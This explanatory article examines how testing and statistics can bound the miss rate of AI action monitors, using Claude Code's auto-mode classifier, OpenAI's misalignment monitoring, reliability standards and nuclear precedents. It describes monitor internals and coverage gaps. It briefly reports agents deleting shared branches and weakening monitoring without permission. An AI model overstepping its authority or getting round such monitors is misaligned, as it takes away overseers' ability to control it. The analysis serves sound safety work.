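# Can testing show that an AI monitor almost never fails?

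## AI monitors and what a failure rate means

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task on a computer through actions such as running commands, editing files and sending network requests. An AI monitor is an automated check, usually also a language model or a smaller trained classifier, that allows, blocks or flags each action that reaches it. Companies use monitors because the older practice of having a person approve every step works badly at an agent's pace. Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and after enough prompts people stop looking closely at what they approve.

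The less often an agent's monitor fails, the more work the agent can safely do without a person watching. If the agent can access a production database or a company's shared code, an operator may find a monitor that misses one in ten dangerous actions far too weak and want assurance that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, or even 1 in 100,000. Whether tests or other evidence can provide that assurance is a statistical question, and the answer depends heavily on what the failure rate measures.

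### One action, from proposal to decision

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents overstepped. In one example adapted from it, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, and remote branches sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

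Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists four subscription plans that start with it switched on. Auto mode first checks each action against some fixed rules. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control. Users can add their own rules for particular commands. A shell command that deletes remote branches normally matches none of these rules, so it goes to the classifier.

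The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive agent cannot talk the classifier into allowing a command. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. A second pass runs only if the first flags the command. It reviews the same input with written reasoning, checking the command against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. Here the deletion is irreversible, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the classifier is designed to block the command. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers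 the matter to a person.

All of this happens before the command runs, but other monitors review actions afterwards. In OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and that can halt the conversation when it finds a problem. By then the action may already be complete, and halting does not reverse it. In the example, the branches might be gone before anybody received an alert. The alert would still have some value, since someone could restore the branches and the agent would not go on to delete anything else. But a blocking monitor that catches 9,999 in 10,000 dangerous actions stops those 9,999 from running, whereas with a monitor that reviews afterwards, all 9,999 may have run before they were caught.

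### The terms

Engineers who build protection systems faced this kind of problem long before AI. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system sits idle most of the time but has to work on the few occasions when it is needed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) classes this as an on-demand function, in contrast to a continuous one such as steering a process minute by minute. It gives a household fuse as an example of something that does both, since a fuse carries current all day and breaks the circuit when the current gets too high. A blocking monitor resembles a fuse because it lets ordinary work through but occasionally has to stop something.

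A *demand* is an occasion when the monitor should act because it has been shown a dangerous action. A classifier may check thousands of harmless commands between demands, and none of those checks tests its ability to catch a dangerous one.

The *miss rate* is the share of demands on which the monitor fails to act. Machine-learning papers call it the false negative rate. The nearest term in reliability engineering is the probability of failure on demand, which Ladkin and Littlewood define as the chance that a program gives a wrong output on an input drawn at random from those it receives in use. Because it depends on those inputs, a miss rate always describes a monitor together with an *operational profile*, which is the kinds of demand the monitor receives in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose half of the dangerous actions are crude deletions, which a monitor always catches, and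 half are data leaks, of which it misses 2%. Its miss rate is 1%. If the deletions stop and the leaks continue, the miss rate doubles to 2%, even though the monitor has not changed.

The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks or flags. Any report of a miss rate should include the false alarm rate, because a monitor that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero.

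*Coverage* is the share of an agent's actions that reach the monitor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can touch. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied 7. Coverage was therefore 7.2%. This is not a defect in itself, since the sandbox confines the rest. Safety depends on coverage of the *dangerous* actions. Some of the 7 denials may have been false alarms, and some of the 713 approvals may have been misses. Neither rate can be calculated from these counts without knowing which of the 720 actions were dangerous.

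Coverage can also depend on a technical choice unrelated to danger. According to OpenAI's API documentation, the misalignment monitor can both watch and halt an agent if the developer's software preserves the conversation in certain ways. Otherwise, it can watch and send alerts but cannot halt anything automatically. It does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks still apply there.

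An *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate that a set of test results does not rule out at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Suppose a tester shows a monitor 30 dangerous actions and it catches all of them. If the trials are independent, a monitor that misses 9.5% of dangerous actions would also catch all 30 about one time in 20, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. A higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so the test rules it out at 95% confidence, and the upper bound is 9.5%. The true rate may be tiny, but the bound does not show how far below 9.5% it is.

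### One in 10,000 of what?

If a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day and 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, they take 10 dangerous actions a day, or 3,650 a year. This example assumes for now that all of them reach the monitor and that every miss does harm. A monitor that misses 10% would then allow 365 harms a year, or one a day. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 0.365 a year, or about one every 2.7 years, and a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow 0.0365 a year, or about one every 27 years.

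Suppose someone says that this company's monitor fails "1 time in 10,000", without saying 10,000 of what. The phrase could mean at least four very different things. For the per-session reading, the table assumes that a session (one continuous piece of work by an agent) contains 100 actions, at most one of which is dangerous.

| Reading of "fails 1 time in 10,000" | Missed dangerous actions it permits | Miss rate per demand it requires |
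|---|---|---|
| Per action | 100 a day | None: the fleet produces only 10 |
| Per session | 1 a day | 10% |
| Per demand | 1 in 2.7 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Per year (a 1 in 10,000 chance of any miss in a year) | 1 in 10,000 years | About 1 in 36.5 million |

On the per-action reading the company could switch the monitor off and still meet the target.

Researchers often count by session because a session is a natural unit to read and judge. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission, in ways its judges rated severe. This figure measures the agents' behaviour. Calculating a monitor's miss rate would require a count of the separate dangerous actions in those sessions and a record of which ones the monitor caught.

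The per-action reading causes a subtler confusion even when everyone says openly that they are using it. Harm per action is how often the agent attempts something dangerous multiplied by how often the monitor misses it, so a low figure can come from either. With no monitor at all, the fleet does harm in 1 action in 100,000, which sounds like an excellent record. Suppose a second fleet of the same size has an agent that attempts something dangerous only once in 10 million actions, and a poor monitor that misses half of those attempts. That fleet has about 18 harms a year, against 365 for the first fleet under the monitor that misses 10%. Judged by harm per action, the poor monitor looks 20 times better, but only because its agent rarely attempts anything dangerous. If a new model version is more reckless, or an attacker plants instructions in the files the agent reads, and dangerous attempts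 rise to 1 in 100,000 actions, the second fleet will have 1,825 harms a year.

The number of harms also depends on coverage, the share of dangerous actions that reach the monitor, and at low miss rates coverage soon matters more than the miss rate. If 1% of the first fleet's dangerous actions never reach the monitor, those actions cause about 36 harms a year, whatever the miss rate. Improving the monitor from 1 miss in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would then prevent about a third of one harm a year, out of nearly 37.

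A developer cannot eliminate misses simply by making the monitor stricter, because false alarms would also increase. The fleet takes 999,990 harmless actions a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% would stop about 10,000 of them to catch 10 dangerous ones.

### Where the target figures have a precedent

Failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per demand mark the two edges of the strictest class in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that face demands only rarely, the levels are bands of average failure probability per demand:

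| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Each band includes its lower edge and excludes its upper one, so a monitor that misses exactly 10% of dangerous actions does not reach level 1. One that misses slightly fewer than 1 in 10,000 reaches level 4, and the scale stops at 1 in 100,000. A reference poster from the equipment maker PR electronics lists the same four bands, and Ladkin and Littlewood use the same four upper limits. Writers on AI have begun to use the scale, and at least one paper misstates it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the level 4 requirement as a failure probability below 1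 in 100,000, but that is the lower edge of the per-demand band, and the upper limit is 1 in 10,000.

Industries that have used the scale for decades are cautious about its top level, level 4. In IEC 61511, the companion standard for process plants such as refineries, the IEC (2003) says that applications needing a single level 4 function are rare. It tells designers to avoid them where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. It permits a level 4 function only after an explicit demonstration by analysis and testing, or based on extensive operating experience together with hardware failure data.

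The per-demand bands also apply only to low demand mode. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) puts the boundary at one demand a year. Above that, a function is in high demand mode, and the standard sets its limits in dangerous failures per hour. Which mode fits an AI monitor depends on whether demands are counted for one user or for the whole fleet. If the fleet above serves 10,000 users at 100 actions a day each, a single user's agent attempts something dangerous about once in 2.7 years, which is low demand. The company that runs the fleet faces 3,650 demands a year. At a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have about 4 dangerous failures per million hours, which falls in level 1, the weakest of the four levels in high demand mode. Level 4 requires fewer than 1 per 100 million hours, so this fleet would need a miss rate below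 about 1 in 42 million.

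## How many failure-free tests a low failure rate requires

Thirty catches in a row gave an upper bound of 9.5%. The same arithmetic gives the number of tests needed for a chosen bound. Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of the demands it meets in real use. It catches one randomly chosen demand with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A monitor that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 demands has a 99% chance of catching 100 in a row and a 37% chance of catching 10,000 in a row. A perfect score on 10,000 demands is therefore weak evidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000.

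For 95% confidence, *n* has to be large enough that a monitor sitting exactly at the target would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the same relation solved for the bound. After n failure-free tests, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A convenient approximation is ln(1/α)/n, which is always slightly too high.

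To allow one miss, the tester adds the chance of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the equation and increases n until the total is 5% again. The table gives exact numbers for tests without a miss and rounds the others to three significant figures.

| Target miss rate | No misses, 95% | No misses, 99% | One miss allowed, 95% | Two misses allowed, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
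| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests. The number of tests is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, so showing a rate one-tenth as high requires ten times as many.

IEC 61508 uses the same numbers, rounded, but applies them strictly. For safety integrity level 4, an informative annex lists 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, in a table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). That is enough to rule out failure rates above 1 in 100,000, the lower edge of the level's band. Ruling out rates above the band's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 would take only about 30,000.

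The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a monitor which passes meets the target. If a developer tested 14 different monitors, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one passed. Readers of a failure-free result should therefore want to know how many monitors, or versions of one monitor, the developer tested.

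### Good monitors that fail

A test sized by this formula rarely passes a monitor that misses more often than the target rate, but it often fails one that misses less often. With 29,956 tests and no misses allowed, a monitor with half the target miss rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the target rate passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 584,000, which is 1/58 of the target rate.

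Allowing a few misses helps, at the price of a longer test:

| True miss rate | No misses in 29,956 | At most one in 47,400 | At most two in 63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the target) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The percentages are the chances of passing. Showing that a monitor meets the target takes a far longer test if the monitor is only twice as good as the target. For such a monitor to pass four times out of five, the tester has to run about 194,000 demands and allow 12 misses. A failed test is therefore poor evidence that a monitor is bad, and a developer who expects to be close to the target should plan for several times the minimum number of demands.

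The tester also has to fix the number of allowed misses before starting. Suppose someone plans a failure-free test of 29,956 demands, sees one miss, and decides to continue to 47,400 under the one-miss rule. A monitor whose failure rate is exactly the target would pass under either rule alone 5% of the time, but it passes 7.6% of the time under the two combined because it gets two chances. Statisticians can design a test that allows an extension and keeps the total at 5%, but they have to do so before testing starts.

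The tester also needs to measure the false alarm rate by running the monitor on harmless actions, with the same version and settings as in the tests for misses. This takes far fewer tests, because the rates of interest are nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000.

### Tests that resemble one another

The formula requires the tests to be independent. For nuclear protection software, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, requires that no test can affect the result of another and that the system starts every test in the same state. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that reactor protection systems meet these conditions fairly easily because operators normally reset them after each shutdown. An AI monitor needs a fresh session for each test. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row, so a tester who fed 100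 dangerous commands into one session would not get 100 separate results.

Similarity between test cases is harder to deal with. Few teams can write 30,000 dangerous actions by hand, so a team might write a few hundred scenarios and have a language model produce many variations of each, changing the file names, wording and programming language. A monitor that recognises one variation will probably recognise the next, so each extra variation adds little evidence about how often the monitor fails.

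Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a test contains n cases in groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), the test carries about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Take an invented example in which a team writes 300 scenarios, generates 100 variations of each, and runs all 30,000 without a miss. Its upper bound at 95% confidence depends on the correlation:

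| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 594 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would ignore, doubles the bound. The formula is only approximate here, because it comes from work on the precision of averages rather than the chance of seeing no misses. A bigger problem is that a failure-free test can't be used to estimate ρ, since every result is the same. The team would have to estimate ρ from other data, perhaps from tests of an earlier, weaker version of the monitor that missed some cases.

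The last row holds whatever the correlation is. A group can pass every test only if it passes the first, so the chance that all 300 groups pass is at most (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If the team drew its scenarios independently from real use, a bound of 1 in 100 is safe, but any tighter bound depends on a judgement about how much the variations differ. Writing more scenarios with fewer variations of each would reduce this problem. With a correlation of 0.5, two variations of each of 15,000 scenarios would be equivalent to 20,000 independent tests, compared with 594 for the original design.

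### Rates beyond the reach of testing

Much of the pessimism about testing for very low failure rates goes back to work on aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm the failure rates that designers of life-critical systems want, between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. They treated the software as a black box, feeding it inputs and checking the outputs without looking inside.

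If a system has a 1 in a billion chance of failing over ten hours, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. Running ten thousand copies side by side would cut the expected wait to 114 years. Estimating the failure rate this way requires at least one observed failure, and a precise estimate would take several.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, a popular way around the problem. Developers test a program, fix the fault behind each failure and test again. The model fits a curve to the improving record and extends it to predict the reliability of the latest version. One experimental program in their data failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the curve continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But faults that rarely cause failures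 take longer to find. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing on average. Across the six programs they analysed, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve holds perfectly over a range where nobody has any data.

Growth models have problems even at modest failure rates. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a command and control system in which testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In a set of IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000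 years of running.

Littlewood's most serious objection, which applies at any failure rate, is that the last repair can introduce a new fault, and tests run before the repair provide no evidence about it. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and restart the count. Under this rule, if a developer retrains an AI monitor's classifier, edits its instructions or moves it to a newer language model, the 29,956 failure-free tests count only for the old version. The retest also needs new demands, because if the developer used the missed cases to improve the monitor, a clean second run on the same demands would partly measure how well it learned those cases.

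### Why 1 in 100,000 is a different case

Butler and Finelli made one exception: testing can confirm an extremely low failure rate for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If the target is still a 1 in a billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission and each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month would need 16 days. They set such systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, where inputs arrive constantly.

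A blocking monitor is much closer to the exception. The fleet described earlier sends its monitor 10 dangerous actions a day, and testing each one takes seconds. The monitor's target failure rates are also far less demanding. The flight-control requirement in Butler and Finelli's example, converted to a rate per input, is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵. Showing a rate that low would take over 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure, about 3.6 billion times as many as showing a rate of 1 in 100,000.

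If each test takes ten seconds, one copy of a monitor would get through 29,956 demands in three and a half days and 299,572 in five weeks. A hundred copies running in parallel would finish the larger test in about eight hours. Any company that runs a fleet of agents could afford this computing. It would stop being affordable at much lower failure rates, such as the 1 in 42 million that the fleet would need for level 4 in high demand mode, which requires about 125 million failure-free demands.

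Making the test cases takes more work than running them. ONR warns that much of the effort in statistical testing goes into specifying the mix of tests and building the equipment to run them, and that deciding automatically whether the system passed each test can be difficult. That decision is comparatively easy for a reactor, since every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. It is harder for an AI monitor, because whether an agent should have deleted some remote branches, for example, depends on what the user meant.

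Even a low rate of labelling errors can be much higher than the failure rate being tested. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the test actions labelled dangerous is actually harmless. A set of 29,956 then contains about 30 harmless actions, and a monitor that correctly allows them appears to have failed 30 times. Someone has to decide which of those cases were real misses, knowing that a single real one fails the test. The result may depend on how one person reads an ambiguous command, which is especially worrying if that person works for the monitor's developer. If the monitor instead blocks a harmless action labelled dangerous, the tester wrongly counts a catch, and this error is harder to notice.

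### What the nuclear industry has done

Nuclear protection software is the closest precedent for tests on this scale. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the primary protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency. It has about 100,000 lines of code and is backed by a much simpler hard-wired system. According to Littlewood, the software was originally required to have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, but the experts who assessed the evidence agreed that it supported only 1 in 1,000. That figure proved sufficient after a second look at the safety case for the whole plant.

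Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of the software went through 5,000 simulated demands, in support of a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. That claim needs 4,603 demands without a failure, or about 6,640 with one, so 5,000 is enough only if the software handled every one correctly. *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) adds that the tests ran on one of the system's four hardware divisions, which vote on whether to shut down. Where the divisions run identical software, testing only one loses little, because each contains the same faults.

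Published accounts of Sizewell B differ on the number of tests, however. Littlewood describes a test of 46,000 demands, enough for 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, but also writes that the tests behind the safety case were not statistically representative of operational demands and so could not support a direct reliability claim. These may be separate rounds of tests, since Littlewood places the statistical testing after licensing. *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995), which Littlewood cites for the larger test, discusses method in its abstract, explaining that a simulator has to reproduce how often each kind of emergency occurs as well as what it looks like. The figure of 5,000 is safer to rely on because it matches the claim the assessors accepted. If that figure is right, the nuclear industry's best-known example of statistical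 testing supports a failure rate ten times higher than the less demanding of the two targets for AI monitors.

A UK study group noted in the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997) that each test at Sizewell B took about five minutes. At that pace, 5,000 tests take 17 days, 46,050 take 160 days, and the 460,515 needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 at 99% confidence take more than four years. The group thought a claim of about 1 in 10,000 might be possible at considerable expense, but ruled out claims orders of magnitude stronger.

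Faster equipment has since made it practical to run more tests on some programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated set-up at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran and checked 320 tests a second on one processor core. At that rate, 460,515 tests would take 24 minutes. The program was a small control algorithm whose answers could be checked against a formal specification, but a monitor that reads an agent's commands has no such specification.

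The plan for the next reactor, Hinkley Point C, is more ambitious. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes a 2017 document from the energy company EDF, which proposed 50,000 tests of the final protection software at 99% confidence. If all of them succeed, they will support a failure rate slightly below 1 in 10,000. When ONR (2024) inspectors visited in March 2024, an earlier version was still in functional testing, so the tests on the final release had presumably not begun.

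ONR asks for about 46,000 failure-free tests to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. It accepts about 7,000 for the same claim when an analyst wants only a best estimate (50% confidence) for a model of the whole plant. ONR also says that 1 in 10,000 is the lowest failure probability anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) already set this limit, and both editions allow for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

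The effort of testing is only one reason for that ceiling. ONR treats statistical tests as support for other evidence, chiefly a demonstration that the developers worked to a high standard and an independent examination of the product that includes analysis of its source code. A claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for one AI monitor would be lower than any ONR accepts for a reactor's protection software, and nobody can read a language model's billions of numerical weights the way an inspector reads source code. The 1997 study group recommended against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. Neural networks have changed a great deal since then, but they are still hard to validate, so the case for an AI monitor would have to rely more on testing.

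### Does software have a failure rate at all?

Some engineers reject the whole approach. The failure rates of metal parts summarise physical processes, such as corrosion and cracking, that are partly random. Software doesn't wear out, and a program either handles a given input correctly every time or fails on it every time. Daniels and Tudor argue that the standard model, in which every run has the same chance of success, is usually false for software, and that people who use it become overconfident in their tests.

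One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. The program works 65,535 times in a row, which looks like overwhelming evidence of reliability, but it is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

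The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the inputs. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' study group accepted that a program which fails once on an input will always fail on it until someone repairs the fault. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which untried inputs would cause a failure. The failure probability is the chance that the next input will cause a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood also defend this position.

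The problem in the example of the counter then seems to be the sampling. The 65,535 successes all came from one unbroken run, so they were not independent draws from the conditions of use. Suppose a tester instead starts each test with the counter at a random value. One value in 65,536 causes a failure, so the program's failure rate is 1 in 65,536. A test of 29,956 such draws would have no failures 63% of the time, and the tester would then correctly conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

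The leap-year example is harder to answer. Testing on random dates would expose the fault, since 29 February is one day in 1,461. But an average failure rate of 1 in 1,461 is a poor description of a program that works perfectly for four years and then fails on everything for a day. Similarly, a monitor with a very low average failure rate could have many misses close together if a new version of the agent started to phrase its commands in a way the monitor did not recognise. A failure-free test bounds only the average failure rate over the mix of demands in the test, not the rate on any single day.

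How much of the objection applies to a system depends on its memory. Daniels and Tudor allow that the standard model may hold for a simple safety interlock that keeps no record of earlier events. A monitor that keeps no memory between judgments is close to this, provided the tester counts the conversation so far as part of each demand. Industries also differ on statistical testing. IEC 61508 recommends it, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not count software failure rates as evidence and relies on disciplined development instead. Daniels and Tudor prefer mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such proof is of little use for a monitor that must recognise dangerous commands, which people and agents can write in endless ways.

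Ashmore argues that even a rough estimate of software's failure rate is useful in practice. Some safety analysts, lacking anything better, assume an implausibly tiny rate, such as 1 in 10³¹. Suppose a system fails if its software and a mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup fails 1 time in 100 and the third part 1 time in 100,000. With the tiny rate for the software, the third part appears to be the main danger, so the engineers work on that. But if the software really fails 1 time in 100, it and the backup fail together 1 time in 10,000 (assuming their failures are unrelated), which is ten times as often as the third part. An estimate of the software's failure rate accurate to within a factor of ten would have kept the engineers from working on the wrong component.

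Monitors built on language models add a second kind of randomness. These models usually choose each word of their output partly by chance, so a monitor can block a command on one run and approve the same command on the next. The objection that fixed software always gives the same answer therefore does not apply to them. The formula still works if p is the chance of a miss averaged over both the demands and the monitor's random variation.

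The value of repeated runs depends on whether a monitor's misses are random. One monitor might always miss the same 1% of demands, while another has a 1% chance of missing any demand. The two look identical when tested once on each of many new demands. If a tester runs 300 demands 100 times each, the repeats add nothing for the first monitor, but each one counts as a new test for the second. Results with no misses cannot show which kind of monitor the tester has, so it is better to run 30,000 different demands once each.

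## What prior evidence and expert judgement can add

The formula for failure-free tests leaves out what an engineer may know about a monitor before the test, such as who built it, how they built it and how well earlier versions did. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with test results. An expert first gives each possible miss rate a weight according to how likely they think it is. These weights, which add up to 100%, are the *prior*. After the test, the expert multiplies the weight on each rate by the chance that a monitor with that rate would have produced the observed results, then rescales the weights to add up to 100% again, which gives the *posterior*.

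Suppose an expert thinks a monitor misses either 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions or 1 in 100,000, and considers the two equally likely. The monitor then catches 3,000 in a row. It would do this 5% of the time at the higher rate and 97% of the time at the lower one, so the expert's belief in the lower rate rises from 50% to 95%. On their own, 3,000 tests without a miss support only a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower. The extra factor of 100 comes from the expert's initial assumption that the rate could not lie between the two.

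An expert who wants to avoid influencing the result might choose a flat prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failure-free tests, the probability that the rate exceeds b is then (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. The classical formula has n in place of n + 1, so the flat prior requires one fewer test. For 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 29,955 tests instead of 29,956. The meaning of the 95% also changes. If the prior is reasonable, it is now the probability that this particular monitor meets the target. A flat prior is less neutral than it looks, however, because before any testing it gives a probability of only 1 in 10,000 that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000.

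### An even chance of another run as long

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failure implies about the future. They considered a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To represent an observer with little prior knowledge, they gave every value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the rescaled weight on each rate is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

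∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

The version for demands is almost identical. With a flat prior, a monitor that has caught n dangerous actions in a row will catch the next m with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 failure-free tests, it has a 50% chance of handling another 30,000 demands without a miss. The fleet described earlier, with 3,650 dangerous actions a year, would take about eight years to produce 30,000 demands. The monitor has an 89% chance of getting through the first year without a miss.

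Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their prior was unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a new program. So they also worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their solutions, the observer gives it a 46% chance before the test, which adds four percentage points. In the other, the observer starts at 49.9%, so the test adds only 0.1 points.

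Nearly twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but doubt had shifted to other questions, such as whether the software that judges each test result is correct. They also corrected the common misreading that their first paper had set a fixed limit of one failure per 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be that a claimed failure rate is true.

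### When doubt outweighs the claim

Few experts can describe a whole prior, but some will commit to one statement about it, such as "I am 99% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Conservative Bayesian inference takes a partial statement like this and finds the most pessimistic prior that agrees with it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the simplest case. An expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y. At worst, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

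(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With x at 0.01 and y at 1 in 100,000, this comes to 0.01001, or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so strengthening the claim to 1 in a billion would barely lower it. The expert would have to be 99.991% confident in the 1 in 100,000 claim to bring the worst case down to 1 in 10,000 without any tests.

Tests change this quickly, because a monitor that misses everything can't pass even one. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior after n failure-free tests still has only two points. The confident share sits at y, and the doubtful share sits at some higher rate z. If z were very high, the clean results would have all but ruled it out, and if it were barely above y it would do little harm, so the worst value lies in between. For 30,000 tests it is about 1 in 23,000. The weights after the tests are

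- at y: 0.99 × (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.7334
- at z: 0.01 × (1 − 0.0000435)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0027

Rescaled, these are 99.63% and 0.37%. The chance of a miss on the next demand is therefore 0.9963 × 0.00001 + 0.0037 × 0.0000435, which is 0.00001012, or about 1 in 98,800. The same calculation for other starting beliefs and shorter tests gives:

| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | No tests | 1,000 failure-free tests | 30,000 failure-free tests |
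|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 98,800 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,300 | 1 in 88,400 |
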